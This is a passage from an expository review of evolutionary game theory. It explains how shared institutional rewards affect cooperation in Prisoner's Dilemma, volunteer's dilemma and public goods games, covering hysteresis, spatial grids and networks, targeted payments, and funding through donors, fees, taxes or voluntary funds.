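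If the institution then lowers the reward again, full cooperation persists until δ falls below 1. The population then drops to the only remaining stable state, in which about one third cooperate. Between δ = 1 and δ = 4/3, the same reward can therefore lead to two very different levels of cooperation, depending on whether the institution has been raising or lowering it. Physicists call this kind of dependence on the past hysteresis.

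The jump also happens in small groups. In the five-player game above, which also has ζ = 1/4, it happens when the pool reaches about 26.8 and 65% cooperate. If the pool is then reduced, full cooperation lasts until the pool falls to 20, when cooperation drops to 19%. In a single group of five, attracting players one at a time took a pool of 30. The random mixture of groups lets a population get past the difficult middle stage with a slightly smaller pool.

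### What this means for cutting a reward

Cuesta and colleagues conclude that an institution may need a very large reward to establish cooperation but can greatly reduce it afterwards. The possible reduction depends on ζ. In very large groups, establishing full cooperation takes a reward 2.8 times as large as sustaining it does if ζ = 0.1, a third larger if ζ = 1/4, and 4% larger if ζ = 0.4. If ζ is 1/2 or more, as in every donation game, establishing full cooperation takes no more than sustaining it. If the reward is just large enough to sustain full cooperation in a population with large groups, cutting it by 10% turns 10% of the population into defectors in the donation game, and about 32% if ζ = 1/2.

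Even when ζ is low, cutting the reward makes full cooperation easier to upset. With ζ = 1/4 and δ = 1.2, the population recovers from any disturbance that turns fewer than 12% into defectors. At δ = 1.05, a disturbance of 3% is enough to reduce cooperation to about 36%. Raising the reward back to 1.2 would then increase cooperation to only 46%. To restore full cooperation, the institution would have to raise the reward above 4/3 again or find another way to move the population past the unstable rest point. It would be safer to keep the reward well above 1, particularly if people make mistakes or newcomers arrive as defectors.

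A temporary reward can be enough to establish lasting cooperation in the Stag Hunt, but not here. Once the shared reward is removed, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again, and defectors earn more than cooperators at every level of cooperation.

### Small groups with a low defection ratio

If ζ is below 1/n, full cooperation becomes stable at a smaller pool than a lone cooperator needs to invade. The three-player game with T = 6, R = 5, P = 4 and S = 0 is an example, since its ζ of 1/4 is less than 1/3. With a pool below 6, everyone ends up defecting. Between 6 and 8, the population goes to full defection or full cooperation, depending on where it starts. With a pool of 7, it reaches full cooperation only if more than 90% of players cooperate at the start.

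Once the pool exceeds 8, a few cooperators can invade, but until it reaches about 8.6, the population settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors. The share of cooperators in this mixture rises to 45% before the population jumps to full cooperation. If the institution then reduces the pool below 6, cooperation disappears, whereas in the five-player game 19% still cooperated. This pattern occurs under a narrower range of conditions as groups grow, because 1/n shrinks. For any fixed ζ, the middle pattern replaces it once groups are large enough.

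### Why more reward can seem to mean less cooperation

If we look only at the Nash equilibria of these games, a larger reward seems, oddly, to make people less cooperative. In the mixed equilibrium of the two-player game with the same payoffs, each player cooperates with probability 86% when the pool is 2.5, 67% when it is 3, and 40% when it is 3.5. The unstable rest point in the table for ζ = 1/4 also falls as the pool grows, from 100% to 67%.

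A larger pool increases the advantage of cooperating at every x, which moves a stable rest point up and an unstable one down. Just below a stable rest point, cooperators earn more than defectors, and just above it they earn less. When the pool grows, cooperators also earn more at the old rest point, so the population moves up to a new balance with more cooperators. Near an unstable rest point, cooperators earn less than defectors just below it and more just above it. When the pool grows, they also earn more at the old rest point, so the point where the two strategies earn the same moves down.

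So a rest point that falls as the reward rises must be unstable, and no population stays there. It is the share of cooperators that a population needs at the start to reach full cooperation. In the two-player game, raising the pool from 2.5 to 3.5 lowers that share from 86% to 40%, so the larger reward helps cooperation spread.

### A public good that needs enough volunteers

A shared reward can also cause sudden jumps in the volunteer's dilemma that Chen and colleagues studied in 2013. As described earlier, each volunteer pays c, and every member of the group loses a larger amount a if fewer than k volunteer. A player's decision affects the outcome only if exactly k − 1 of the others volunteer. In a well-mixed population, the condition for a rest point is therefore

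a × (probability that exactly k − 1 of the others volunteer) + ρ[1 − (1 − x)^n]/(nx) = c.

The first term is new, and it is largest when the others are likely to be exactly one volunteer short. The second term is the familiar share of the pool.

Chen and colleagues often use groups of 20 that need ten volunteers, with c equal to 12% of a. Without a reward, the condition has two solutions, an unstable one at about 37% volunteers and a stable one at about 58%. Full defection is also stable, so a population that starts below 37% ends up with no volunteers, although it could sustain 58%. Chen and colleagues call this a defection trap.

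Chen and colleagues measure the pool by the reward ratio p = ρ/(nc), which compares it with the total cost if everybody volunteered. (In a donation game, δ makes the same comparison.) Full defection becomes unstable once p exceeds 1/n, which is 5% in groups of 20, but this is not enough to provide the public good. At p = 15%, a population starting from full defection stops at about 14% volunteers, or three per group, and almost no group gets the ten it needs. A much better stable state exists at 61% volunteers, where nearly nine groups in ten succeed. An unstable rest point lies between the two stable states. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues prove that a shared reward can produce this arrangement of three rest points, which the Prisoner's Dilemma never has.

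Changing the size of the groups can move the population out of the low state. Suppose ten volunteers are still required and p stays at 15%, so the pool grows in proportion to the group. As groups grow from 20 to 26 members, volunteering rises slightly, from 14% to 16%. At 27 members, the low state disappears and volunteering jumps to 46%. If the groups then shrink back to 20, volunteering rises further, to 61%.

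Growth helps because ten volunteers are a smaller fraction of a larger group, so a player's choice is more likely to be decisive even at a low rate of volunteering. When the groups shrink again, most still have about as many volunteers as they need, and quitting remains risky. The population keeps the higher rate of volunteering for the same reason that it keeps full cooperation when the reward falls from 4/3 to 1 in the earlier example. Few institutions, though, could enlarge and then shrink their groups just to use this effect.

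A larger reward is the more practical solution. In groups of 20, with the same costs, a p of about 21% removes the low state, and the population rises to 62% volunteers. The reward pool is then 4.2c, compared with the 20c needed to refund everyone. Smaller groups need a higher p, since ten volunteers are then most of the group. Removing the low state, and with it the hysteresis, at every group size from 11 up requires a p of about 46%.

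Chen and colleagues also identify a level of p above which there is only one stable outcome, whatever the ratio of c to a. This level is about 28% for groups of 20 that need ten volunteers. They describe rewards above this level as safely overcoming the trap, but most groups can still fall short of ten volunteers. This happens, for example, when c is 90% of a and p is 30%, which leads every population to about 33% volunteers.

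When volunteers give up little compared with the loss, the reward can be temporary. With c at 12% of a, removing the pool would reduce volunteering only from 62% to 58%. *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) reports a similar result when some players fund the reward themselves. Players who contribute to the public good but not to the reward fund eventually displace those who support the fund, and it collapses. If the loss from falling short of the required number is large enough, cooperation survives without the fund.

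In *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, Góis, Santos and colleagues (2019) simulated a similar game in a finite population, where chance also plays a part. The population had 50 players, who played in groups of ten. If a group had fewer than five cooperators, its members had a 50% chance of losing everything they had left. As the shared reward grew, fewer cooperators were needed to get cooperation started, and eventually there was no minimum. The population then spent most of its time at intermediate levels of cooperation.

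## What changes when players interact only with neighbours?

In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors receive the same help on average, so a defector's payoff is higher by the cost of cooperating. If people play with and copy only their neighbours, cooperators tend to have other cooperators next to them and so receive more help than defectors do. Biologists call this effect network reciprocity.

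Martin Nowak and Robert May published the best-known example of play between neighbours in 1992. They put players on a square grid, where each plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with the adjacent players. After every round, each player copies the neighbour who earned the most, unless the player earned at least as much. Cooperation can last under this rule even though nobody rewards it or remembers what anyone else did.

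### How a cluster protects cooperators

Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, re-ran this setting on a grid of 10,000 players. Each has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and the payoffs are R = 1, P = S = 0 and a temptation T between 1 and 2. (With P equal to S, this is a borderline Prisoner's Dilemma.) A block of nine cooperators in a sea of defectors gives these payoffs:

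| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the block | 8 | 8 |
| Middle of a side | 5 | 5 |
| Corner of the block | 3 | 3 |
| Best-placed defector outside | 3 | 3T |

If T = 1.8, the best-placed defectors earn 5.4, more than any cooperator on the edge of the block. But every cooperator on the edge also touches the central cooperator, who earns 8, so they copy the centre and keep cooperating. The block survives as long as 3T is below 8. If T is below 5/3, it also grows, because a defector beside the block earns less than 5 and copies the cooperator in the middle of the side, who earns 5.

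But a block can protect cooperators only once it has formed. A lone cooperator earns 0, sees neighbours earning T, and defects in the next round. Nowak and May started with many cooperators, some of whom were already next to each other. Even starting with many cooperators may not be enough. Segovia-Martin started with half the players cooperating, and after 100 rounds 43% cooperated at T = 1.60, 21% at T = 1.65 and only 0.02% at T = 1.67. At T = 1.67, the only clusters that survive are complete rectangles of at least three by three, and random starts rarely produce one. On a grid of 10,000, 0.02% is an average of two players, so fewer than one run in four can have ended with a block of nine.

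Clustering therefore explains how cooperation survives but not how the first large group of cooperators forms. Jiménez and colleagues propose that a shared reward could create that group.

### A shared reward on a grid

Jiménez and colleagues use the donation game on a square grid of N players. The grid's opposite edges join, so nobody is at a border, and each player has four neighbours. Players copy the best earner, as in Nowak and May's model. An outside body divides the pool ρ among all the cooperators in the population, of whom there are N_C. If V of a player's neighbours cooperate, the payoffs are

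cooperator: Vb − 4c + ρ/N_C

defector: Vb.

Each player interacts only with neighbours, while all cooperators on the grid share the reward. A new cooperator helps only four people but reduces every other cooperator's share, however far away they are.

Full cooperation requires a share of at least 4c for each of the N players, so the scaled reward is δ = ρ/(4cN).

Suppose that a single cooperator appears among defectors. It pays 4c, gets nothing from its neighbours and collects the whole pool, so it earns ρ − 4c. Each of its four neighbours receives one gift and earns b. The neighbours copy the cooperator if

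ρ > b + 4c.

In a single group, a lone cooperator with four partners needed a pool of only 4c, because it compared its payoff from cooperating with the 0 it would get by defecting. Here it has to earn more than neighbours who have just benefited from its gifts, so b matters at the start.

The cooperators then form a diamond, which grows by one layer per round. After two or more rounds, all the cooperators on its edge except the four at the tips have two cooperating neighbours and earn 2b − 4c plus their share. The defectors they touch also have two cooperating neighbours and earn 2b. At the four tips, both numbers of cooperating neighbours are one instead of two. In either case the benefits cancel out, and the defectors switch if

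ρ/N_C > 4c.

After t rounds, the diamond has 2t² + 2t + 1 members. It stops growing once it has enough members to reduce each share to 4c or less.

For example, take N = 10,000, b = 1, c = 0.4 and δ = 0.1. The pool is then 1,600 per round, and the diamond grows as long as each share exceeds 1.6:

| Round | Cooperators | Share of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 5 | 320 |
| 2 | 13 | 123 |
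| 10 | 221 | 7.24 |
| 21 | 925 | 1.73 |
| 22 | 1,013 | 1.58 |

Jiménez and colleagues give the final size as that of the largest diamond with no more than δN members. In this example δN is 1,000, so their formula gives 925. But with 925 cooperators each share is still 1.73, which by their own growth condition is enough to make the neighbouring defectors switch. The diamond gains one more layer and stops at 1,013. It grows past 925 because players respond to the share they have just seen, not to the smaller one that their switch will produce.

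Either way, about 10% of the population cooperates. A reward of δ = 0.1 produces the same level of cooperation for the donation game in a well-mixed population with large groups, so the grid has not made the reward more effective so far.

### What happens when the reward ends

On the grid, cooperation can last even after the institution stops paying any reward. In a well-mixed population, full cooperation can survive a cut in the reward under some conditions, but even then it fails when δ falls below 1.

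Without the reward, a cooperator on the edge of the diamond earns less than the defectors next to it. With b = 1 and c = 0.4, most edge cooperators earn 0.4 and the best-placed defectors earn 2. But every edge cooperator also touches a cooperator inside the diamond who has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4(b − c), or 2.4. Edge cooperators copy this player rather than the defectors if

4(b − c) > 2b, that is, if c < b/2.

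The defectors don't switch either, because the only cooperators they touch earn less than they do. The diamond therefore stays the same size. In the example, the institution could stop after 22 payments totalling 35,200. The 1,013 cooperators would keep creating a surplus of about 2,430 per round, since each gives four gifts that are worth 1 apiece and cost 0.4 apiece.

If c = 0.7, the players inside the diamond earn only 1.2, and the edge cooperators copy the defectors instead. Each layer that switches to defection exposes the next, until no cooperators remain. To prevent this, the institution would have to pay the reward forever.

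The condition c < b/2 assumes that no defector touches more than two cooperators. Jiménez and colleagues also consider a single defector appearing in a population of cooperators when there is no reward. This defector earns 4b, more than any cooperator can, so its four neighbours copy it. Each of them then touches three cooperators and earns 3b. If c is below b/4, cooperators with four cooperating neighbours earn more than 3b, and defection stops spreading at five defectors. If c is between b/4 and b/2, defection spreads in a cross with jagged edges, but many cooperators survive. If c is above b/2, defection takes over the whole grid.

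At c = 0.4, the diamond therefore survives the end of the reward, but it would be damaged if one of its inner members defected by mistake. The model has no such mistakes, because players only copy others.

### Starting with several cooperators

Jiménez and colleagues also simulated a 100 × 100 grid that started with 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 cooperators in random places. They set b = 1, used costs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and averaged 100 runs for each setting. Most runs stabilised after about 100 rounds.

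With one initial cooperator, the results matched the calculation. With more, the final level of cooperation was higher, especially when the cost was low. Ten initial cooperators, or 0.1% of the population, were enough for a small reward to produce a lot of cooperation at all three costs. At c = 0.7, the final level hardly depended on the initial number of cooperators, provided there were several. At c = 0.2, 1,000 initial cooperators established cooperation without any reward, as in Nowak and May's work.

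This is partly because many diamonds grow at once, so the last layer adds more people. If 100 cooperators start far apart, with c = 0.4 and δ = 0.1 as before, there are 500 after one round, and each gets 3.2. This is enough for every diamond to grow again, which brings the total to 1,300 before growth stops.

The shape of the clusters probably matters too. A diamond has a stepped edge, but merged clusters are irregular and can have straight edges. A defector next to a straight edge touches only one cooperator and earns 1. That cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 − 4c, which is 1.4 at c = 0.4. A straight edge can therefore advance without a reward whenever c is below b/2. At c = 0.2, the same cooperator earns 2.2, which is enough to convert even a defector who touches two cooperators.

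Jiménez and colleagues say that the reward works even when it changes the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma only a little. The change can be small once many people cooperate, but it is large at the beginning. With a pool of 1,600, the first ten cooperators collect 160 each in a game where a gift is worth 1.

### When a larger reward does harm

In the grid simulations at c = 0.2, raising the reward sometimes lowered the final level of cooperation when the initial number of cooperators was moderate or large. In the well-mixed model, a larger reward only appeared to have this effect, because the rest points that fell as the reward rose were unstable.

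Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the clusters. A larger reward makes them grow until they overlap, leaving ragged edges where some defectors touch three cooperators. Such a defector earns 3. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 3.2 even without the reward, but on a ragged edge many cooperators have no such neighbour to copy, so they copy the defector. If the reward rises further, the cooperators' shares become large enough to outweigh the defectors' advantage, and cooperation recovers.

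A large reward can also leave cooperation more vulnerable when it ends. Jiménez and colleagues started runs with 100 cooperators and switched the reward off at step 100:

| Cost | After a reward of δ = 0.1 | After a reward of δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.2 | cooperation persists | cooperation persists |
| c = 0.4 | cooperation persists | cooperation falls from nearly 100% to about 60% |
| c = 0.7 | cooperation disappears | cooperation disappears |

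At c = 0.4, the smaller reward leaves separate clusters of cooperators surrounded by defectors, and these clusters survive unchanged. The larger reward brings almost everyone to cooperate, but the few remaining defectors are isolated or in lines, with many cooperators to exploit. While the reward lasts, each cooperator gets about 0.8, so one with four cooperating neighbours earns 3.2, while a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3. Without the reward, the cooperator earns only 2.4, and defection spreads from the remaining defectors. Still, 60% cooperation without any further reward is far more than a well-mixed population could keep.

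### How much depends on copying the best earner

Edge cooperators survive after the reward ends only because they copy someone who earns even more than the successful defectors next to them. Suppose instead that each player compares payoffs with one randomly chosen neighbour, as under the Fermi rule. At c = 0.4, an edge cooperator earning 0.4 has an even chance of picking a defector, who typically earns 2. If payoffs strongly influence copying, the cooperator will almost certainly copy that defector, while the defector will almost never copy the cooperator. The diamond would start to lose cooperators from its edge.

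The growth of the diamond depends less on the rule. When each share exceeds 4c, most cooperators on the edge earn more than the defectors they touch, so comparing with a random neighbour also favours cooperation. A shared reward could therefore still support cooperators while it lasts, but the claim that they can persist after it ends is much less certain.

Jiménez and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. When payoffs only slightly influence which strategies spread, selection favours cooperators if b/c is greater than the average number of neighbours. With four neighbours, c would have to be below b/4, a stricter limit than b/2 that would rule out a cost of 0.4.

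People may not follow either rule. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues compared two kinds of network in an experiment and found the same level of cooperation in both (*Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoners Dilemma*). Participants were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had just done so, and they ignored how much their neighbours earned. If people don't copy successful neighbours, a cluster can't protect its members in the way the model describes.

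### Grids and random networks

*The Shared Reward Dilemma on Structured Populations* (2009) extends the work on shared rewards to random networks and to neighbourhoods of different sizes. As on the four-neighbour grid, a single cooperator can invade a population of defectors over an important range of conditions. On random networks, cooperation declines as players have more neighbours. Square grids support more cooperation than random networks, and in some conditions almost everyone on a grid cooperates even when neighbourhoods are large.

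Segovia-Martin's simulations, which have no reward, suggest why grids do better. They include both a grid and a random network, with eight neighbours per player in each. On a grid, two neighbours of the same player are often neighbours of each other, so cooperators can form compact blocks. Such links between neighbours are rare in a large random network. The typical surviving cluster there at high temptation is a star, made up of one cooperator and its eight neighbours.

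A star is very hard to destroy, because its outer members all copy the centre, who earns 8. But it can't grow, because each outer member has only one cooperating neighbour and so earns 1, less than the defectors just outside, who earn T. At T = 1.45, cooperation had already fallen to about 19% on the random network but was still high on the grid.

The 2009 study also concludes that population structure never reduces cooperation under a shared reward. This is not obvious, since a shared reward often turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Snowdrift, where structure can make cooperation rarer. Nor does it hold for every kind of reward. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) analyses a game in which rewarding others is itself a strategy that competes with defection. As rewards become stronger, they first start to work in the well-mixed population, and the structured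 population has the advantage only once they are stronger still. (Models also disagree about whether structure protects cooperators from defectors who reward one another.)

### Which cooperators should get the money?

Sharing a pool equally among all cooperators is a wasteful way to make a cluster grow. In the earlier example, the diamond with 925 members has only 84 on its edge. The other 841 have no defecting neighbours to win over, and they already earn enough to keep the edge cooperators from switching. If the institution paid only the 84, slightly more than 1.6 each would be enough, or about 135 per round instead of 1,600. But it would have to know which cooperators have defecting neighbours.

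Several researchers have compared local and global schemes of this kind, usually with a fixed bonus for each eligible cooperator instead of a shared pool. On square grids, a study by Han and colleagues in 2018 found that it was cheapest to pay cooperators who had exactly one defecting neighbour. Cimpeanu, Santos and Han (2023), in *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?*, tested whether this also works on scale-free networks, where most players have few links and a few "hubs" have very many. They simulated 5,000 players who copied the best earner, and compared three rules for deciding whom to pay:

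- all cooperators, but only while cooperation in the whole population is at or below a set level
- cooperators with few cooperating neighbours
- cooperators with many links.

On networks where a player's neighbours are rarely linked to each other, the first two rules could leave fewer cooperators than no reward at all. This happened when the institution paid many cooperators too little to win over defectors. The payments let scattered cooperators survive among defectors, who exploited them and could then invade larger groups of cooperators. In one example, the institution paid a bonus of 5 whenever no more than 80% of the population cooperated, and cooperation rose and fell in cycles instead of settling, so the institution kept paying.

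The reward was much safer in networks where a player's neighbours are often linked to each other, as a person's friends tend to be. Small payments to the few remaining cooperators could start clusters of cooperators that resisted invasion by defectors. Waiting until cooperators were rare and then paying all of them cost the least.

Paying only well-connected cooperators never backfired in these runs, but it was expensive because only very large bonuses influenced the hubs. A combined rule paid cooperators with few cooperating neighbours but skipped the 5% of players with the fewest links. It cost less than either rule alone and did no harm.

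When Cimpeanu and colleagues tested the Fermi rule on networks of 2,000 players, however, small payments could backfire on both kinds of network. Paying according to the neighbourhood gave the best results for the money if the institution chose the amounts well, and the worst if it did not. The cheapest effective schemes still cost at most a tenth as much on networks where a player's neighbours are often linked to each other.

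Chen and Perc (2014) ask in *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments* how an institution should divide a limited budget between hubs, the players with many links, and other players. In their public goods game on a scale-free network, each group's budget is proportional to its size. With a multiplier of 1 and a per-head budget g of 0.5, equal rewards led everyone to cooperate. When hubs got more, most players cooperated, but some defectors survived because cooperators with few links earned too little. When hubs got less, defectors took over most of the network.

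When Chen and Perc doubled the multiplier, favouring the hubs worked better. Cooperation then spread from the hubs to the players with few links, and could take over the whole network at a per-head budget of only 0.3. So an institution would do well to start with equal rewards if it knows little about how productive cooperation is. Equal rewards also require no information about who is linked to whom.

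*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) looks beyond the number of cooperators to social welfare, defined as everyone's total payoff minus what the institution spends. The study simulates a grid of 10,000 players on which the institution pays all cooperators whenever cooperation is below a set level. Among bonuses that produced roughly the same high level of cooperation, the cheapest for the institution often did not give the highest welfare. An institution that tries only to minimise its own spending may therefore choose a worse scheme for the population.

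The timing of payments also matters. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for the cheapest way to bring cooperation to a desired level on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, in *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations*. The cheapest incentive stays constant over time, whereas a shared pool pays each cooperator a lot at first and less later. *Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games* (2023) extends this kind of analysis to mixtures of reward and punishment, with similar results on several types of network.

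Rewarding cooperators can also fail to increase cooperation. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), players interact on a square grid, and some cooperators give up part of their own payoff to reward or punish others. When an institution rewarded only the cooperators who did neither, cooperation was no higher than without an institution. Rewarding those who punished defectors worked better, and rewarding the other cooperators as well brought no further improvement.

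## Who pays for the reward, and can defectors exploit it?

In the models described so far, the reward pool comes from outside. Someone has to supply it, and it can be large. Ten players in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 need a pool of 90 per round for full cooperation. Cuesta and colleagues call the origin of the money an important issue and leave most of it to later work. The pool could come from a donor, a compulsory fee, a tax on the players' earnings or voluntary contributions. These sources do not all give the players the same incentives.

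### An outside donor

A donor has a reason to pay if it benefits from the cooperation. Cuesta and colleagues mention companies that reward customers for useful information about their buying habits. In the ten-player game, each additional 9 the donor puts in the pool supports one more cooperator. The donor would do best to pay for all ten if it gains more than 9 from each, and for none if it gains less.

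It also matters whether the donor rewards volunteering itself or only success. In the volunteer's dilemma, Chen and colleagues assume that volunteers receive the reward even if there are too few of them to produce the public good. They note that some rewards depend on success. Making this reward depend on success would remove its main advantage. If a group needs three volunteers, a lone volunteer would bear the cost and receive nothing, so full defection would remain an equilibrium no matter how large the reward pool is.

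### An equal fee

If the players must instead fund the pool themselves, each paying ρ/n whether they cooperate or not, the fee lowers a cooperator's payoff and a defector's payoff by the same amount. The Nash equilibria and the results of the replicator equation and the imitation rules therefore stay the same, because they depend only on differences in payoff. For example, a pool of 90 has the same effect on behaviour whether a donor provides it or ten players pay 9 each.

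With a fee of 9 and full cooperation, each player receives nine gifts worth 27 in total, spends 9 on gifts to others, pays the fee and gets 9 back from the pool. That leaves 18, compared with 0 if everyone defects and there is no scheme. (A single player who defected would also end up with 18, so a real incentive requires a fee slightly above 9.) In a large well-mixed population that forms groups of ten at random, lower fees have these effects:

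| Fee per player | Pool per group | Cooperators | Average payoff after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | none | −0.9 |
| 1.8 | 18 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 4.5 | 45 | 50% | 9.0 |
| 7.2 | 72 | 80% | 14.4 |
| 9 | 90 | 100% | 18 |

A very small fee is worse than none, because everyone pays it and nobody cooperates. At higher fees, increasing the fee by 1 raises the average payoff by about 2, or by (b − c)/c in general.

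The table assumes that the institution keeps the money if a group has no cooperators. If it returned the money, the first player to cooperate would give up a refund, so the fee would no longer cancel exactly. The smallest pool that attracts a lone cooperator would rise from 9 to 10.

Because of the fee, the reward is in effect a transfer from defectors to cooperators. If nine of the ten players cooperate, everyone pays 9 and each cooperator gets 10 back, so the defector's 9 is split equally among the nine cooperators. If all ten cooperate, each gets back what they paid.

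The fee cancels out only if nobody can avoid it. *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation* (Sasaki, 2013) notes that most models of institutional incentives make participation compulsory, and analyses games that people can decline to join. If people could decline a fee of 0.9, for example, everyone would be better off staying out, because nobody cooperates at that level and members only lose the fee. An equal fee is therefore easiest to imagine for problems that people cannot opt out of. Sasaki and Uchida give energy and the environment as examples.

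Players could also repay a donor later through an equal fee. In the earlier grid example, 22 payments totalling 35,200 established a lasting cluster of 1,013 cooperators among 10,000 players. A fee of 0.1 per player per round would repay this sum, without interest, in 36 rounds. The fee would not disturb the cluster, because it would leave the differences between neighbours' payoffs unchanged. The average player would earn about 0.24 per round before the fee, but the fee would be unfair to defectors far from the cluster, who would earn nothing and get no benefit from it.

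### A tax on earnings

A tax takes more from players who earn more, so it does not cancel out. *Incentives to Cooperate in Network Formation* (Lugo and Jimenez, 2005) studies such a tax for the Prisoner's Dilemma on networks. Everyone pays into a pool, and the cooperators divide it. Jiménez and colleagues point out that such a pool grows with the average payoff.

The donation game shows how much this changes. Suppose a group takes a fraction τ (the Greek letter tau) of everyone's earnings and divides the proceeds equally among its k cooperators. The cooperators all earn the same, so their own taxes simply come back to them, and only the defectors' taxes matter. Cooperating still costs a player c per partner, but now it also brings in τb per partner:

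- If the partner cooperates, the player avoids losing τb in tax on the partner's gift.
- If the partner defects, the partner pays τb on each of the k gifts it receives, and the k cooperators divide this money, so each gets τb.

The total advantage of cooperating is therefore (n − 1)(τb − c), which is positive if τ is greater than c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the tax rate has to exceed one third.

This advantage does not depend on how many others cooperate. Although cooperators share the pool, the tax works like a fixed bonus because each new cooperator adds as much to the pool as they take out. No mixture of cooperators and defectors is stable, so everyone ends up cooperating above one third and defecting below it.

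The tax also gives the first cooperator much less than a fixed pool does. At a tax rate of 40%, a lone cooperator among nine defectors gains 1.8 by cooperating, compared with 81 under a fixed pool of 90. But the tax needs less money at full cooperation. A rate of one third collects 6 from each player, or 60 in total, instead of 90. This is enough because a player who defected would earn 27 and pay 9 in tax, the same as the fee.

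The benefit b has no effect on what players choose when the pool is fixed, but when a tax funds the reward, b determines how high the rate must be for players to cooperate. If each gift were worth 300 to the recipient, a tax of just over 0.3% would be enough, but if it were worth 1.1, the rate would have to exceed 91%. Taxing earnings is therefore a practical way to fund cooperation only if cooperation is highly productive.

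If everyone defects in the donation game, there are no earnings to tax, so the pool is empty. The first cooperator creates the income that funds the reward. Cuesta and colleagues mention this kind of feedback as a reason to study taxes, and expect the results to vary widely. The donation game is a simple case because defecting gains the same amount against either kind of partner. In games where mutual defection pays something, the tax raises money from the start, and the first cooperator would receive all of it.

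On a grid where players copy the best earner, cooperation again needs a higher tax rate τ to start spreading than to keep spreading. A lone cooperator pays 4c and collects 4τb in tax from its four neighbours, who each keep (1 − τ)b. They copy the cooperator if τ exceeds (b + 4c)/(5b), which is 52% for b = 1 and c = 0.4. The cluster then keeps growing as long as τ is above c/b, or 40%, assuming that players can deduct their losses. Unlike a fixed pool, the tax pool does not run short when there are many cooperators to pay.

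The simulations of Lugo and Jimenez also produced high cooperation. Players copied their highest-earning neighbour, and on some networks dissatisfied players could replace their neighbours. On those networks, cooperation became widespread without a tax only if many players cooperated at the start. With the tax, one initial cooperator was enough, and cooperation stayed high after the tax ended. However, as with the donor's reward on a grid, this persistence may depend on players copying the best earner.

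### A voluntary fund

A fee or a tax requires someone with the power to collect it. Otherwise, the players have to fund the reward voluntarily, and each would rather leave this to the others. Someone who cooperates but does not help pay for the incentives that sustain cooperation is called a second-order free rider. The problem arises because a system of sanctions is itself a public good (Sasaki and Unemi, 2011, *Replicator dynamics in public goods games with reward funds*). A reward fund may therefore just replace the question of why people cooperate with the question of why they pay for rewards (*Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*).

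Sasaki and Uchida's model has three strategies. Rewarders pay c towards a public good and c′ into a reward fund. Cooperators pay only c, and defectors pay nothing. The fund grows by a factor r′, and everyone who contributed to the public good gets an equal share, including the cooperators. If a group has m contributors to the public good and i of them are rewarders, each contributor receives c′r′i/m.

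*Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015) compares such a fund to a matching fund for charity, in which an outside body adds to what people donate. This extra money is essential. A lone rewarder among defectors pays c + c′ and collects c′r′, so it does better than the defectors only if

c′(r′ − 1) > c.

If nothing were added to the contributions (r′ = 1), the rewarder would get back only its own money and would still have to pay for the public good. So even a voluntary fund needs an outside donor, or some other way to make contributions worth more than they cost.

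Sasaki and Uchida use groups of five with c = c′ = 0.1 and r′ = 2.5. A lone rewarder pays 0.2 and receives 0.25, which leaves it 0.05 ahead of the defectors, so rewarders spread. But in a group of five rewarders, one who kept the 0.1 instead of paying it into the fund would lose only 0.05 in rewards. Withholding the payment is profitable whenever the number of contributors, m, is greater than r′, which here means at least three. Free riders who cooperate but don't pay into the fund then displace the rewarders.

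What happens next depends on the type of public good. In Sasaki and Unemi's earlier model, which uses the ordinary public goods game, defectors displace the cooperators once the fund is gone. Rewarders can then invade again, so the population cycles through the three strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and cooperation returns repeatedly but never lasts.

Sasaki and Uchida instead use a public good that needs a minimum number of contributors. For example, everyone might receive a benefit of 1 if at least three of the five players contribute, and half that otherwise. Without a fund, the population can sustain 76% contributors, but if it starts with fewer than 24%, it ends up with none. With the fund, it reaches 76% from any starting mixture of the three strategies, and the fund then disappears.

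The fund gets the population past 24% contributors because contributors are still rare at that point. Few players share the reward, so each 0.1 a rewarder pays in returns about 0.16 on average. At 76% contributors, the same payment returns less than 0.07, and nobody has a reason to keep paying into the fund. By then, however, a player has a 20% chance of being the contributor who saves the group from losing 0.5, which is worth 0.1 on average, exactly the cost of contributing.

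For this to work with the same costs, the loss must exceed about 27% of the benefit. Otherwise, the population can keep cycling. If the public good needs all five contributors, a loss of just over 10% is enough, and everyone ends up contributing. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such threshold, so nothing stops defectors from returning once its reward fund disappears.

The same three-way competition can occur on networks. In *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2010), some cooperators give up some of their own payoff to reward others, and the rest are second-order free riders. Rewards helped most when cooperation itself was not very productive. Moderate rewards sometimes worked better than high ones because the three strategies began to cycle. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* also finds such cycles when rewards are strong, and in that study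 the cycles keep defectors from taking over completely.

One possible solution is to give a larger share to those who pay for the incentives. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* includes a bonus for players who contribute to another public fund as well as to the public good. In *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation*, anyone who gives incentives for cooperating also gives incentives for supporting the system. This can stabilise cooperation without a central fund, but only because players in the model cannot give the first kind of incentive without the second. If they could, those who gave only the first kind would be third-order free riders and would destabilise cooperation again.

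### Defectors who pose as cooperators

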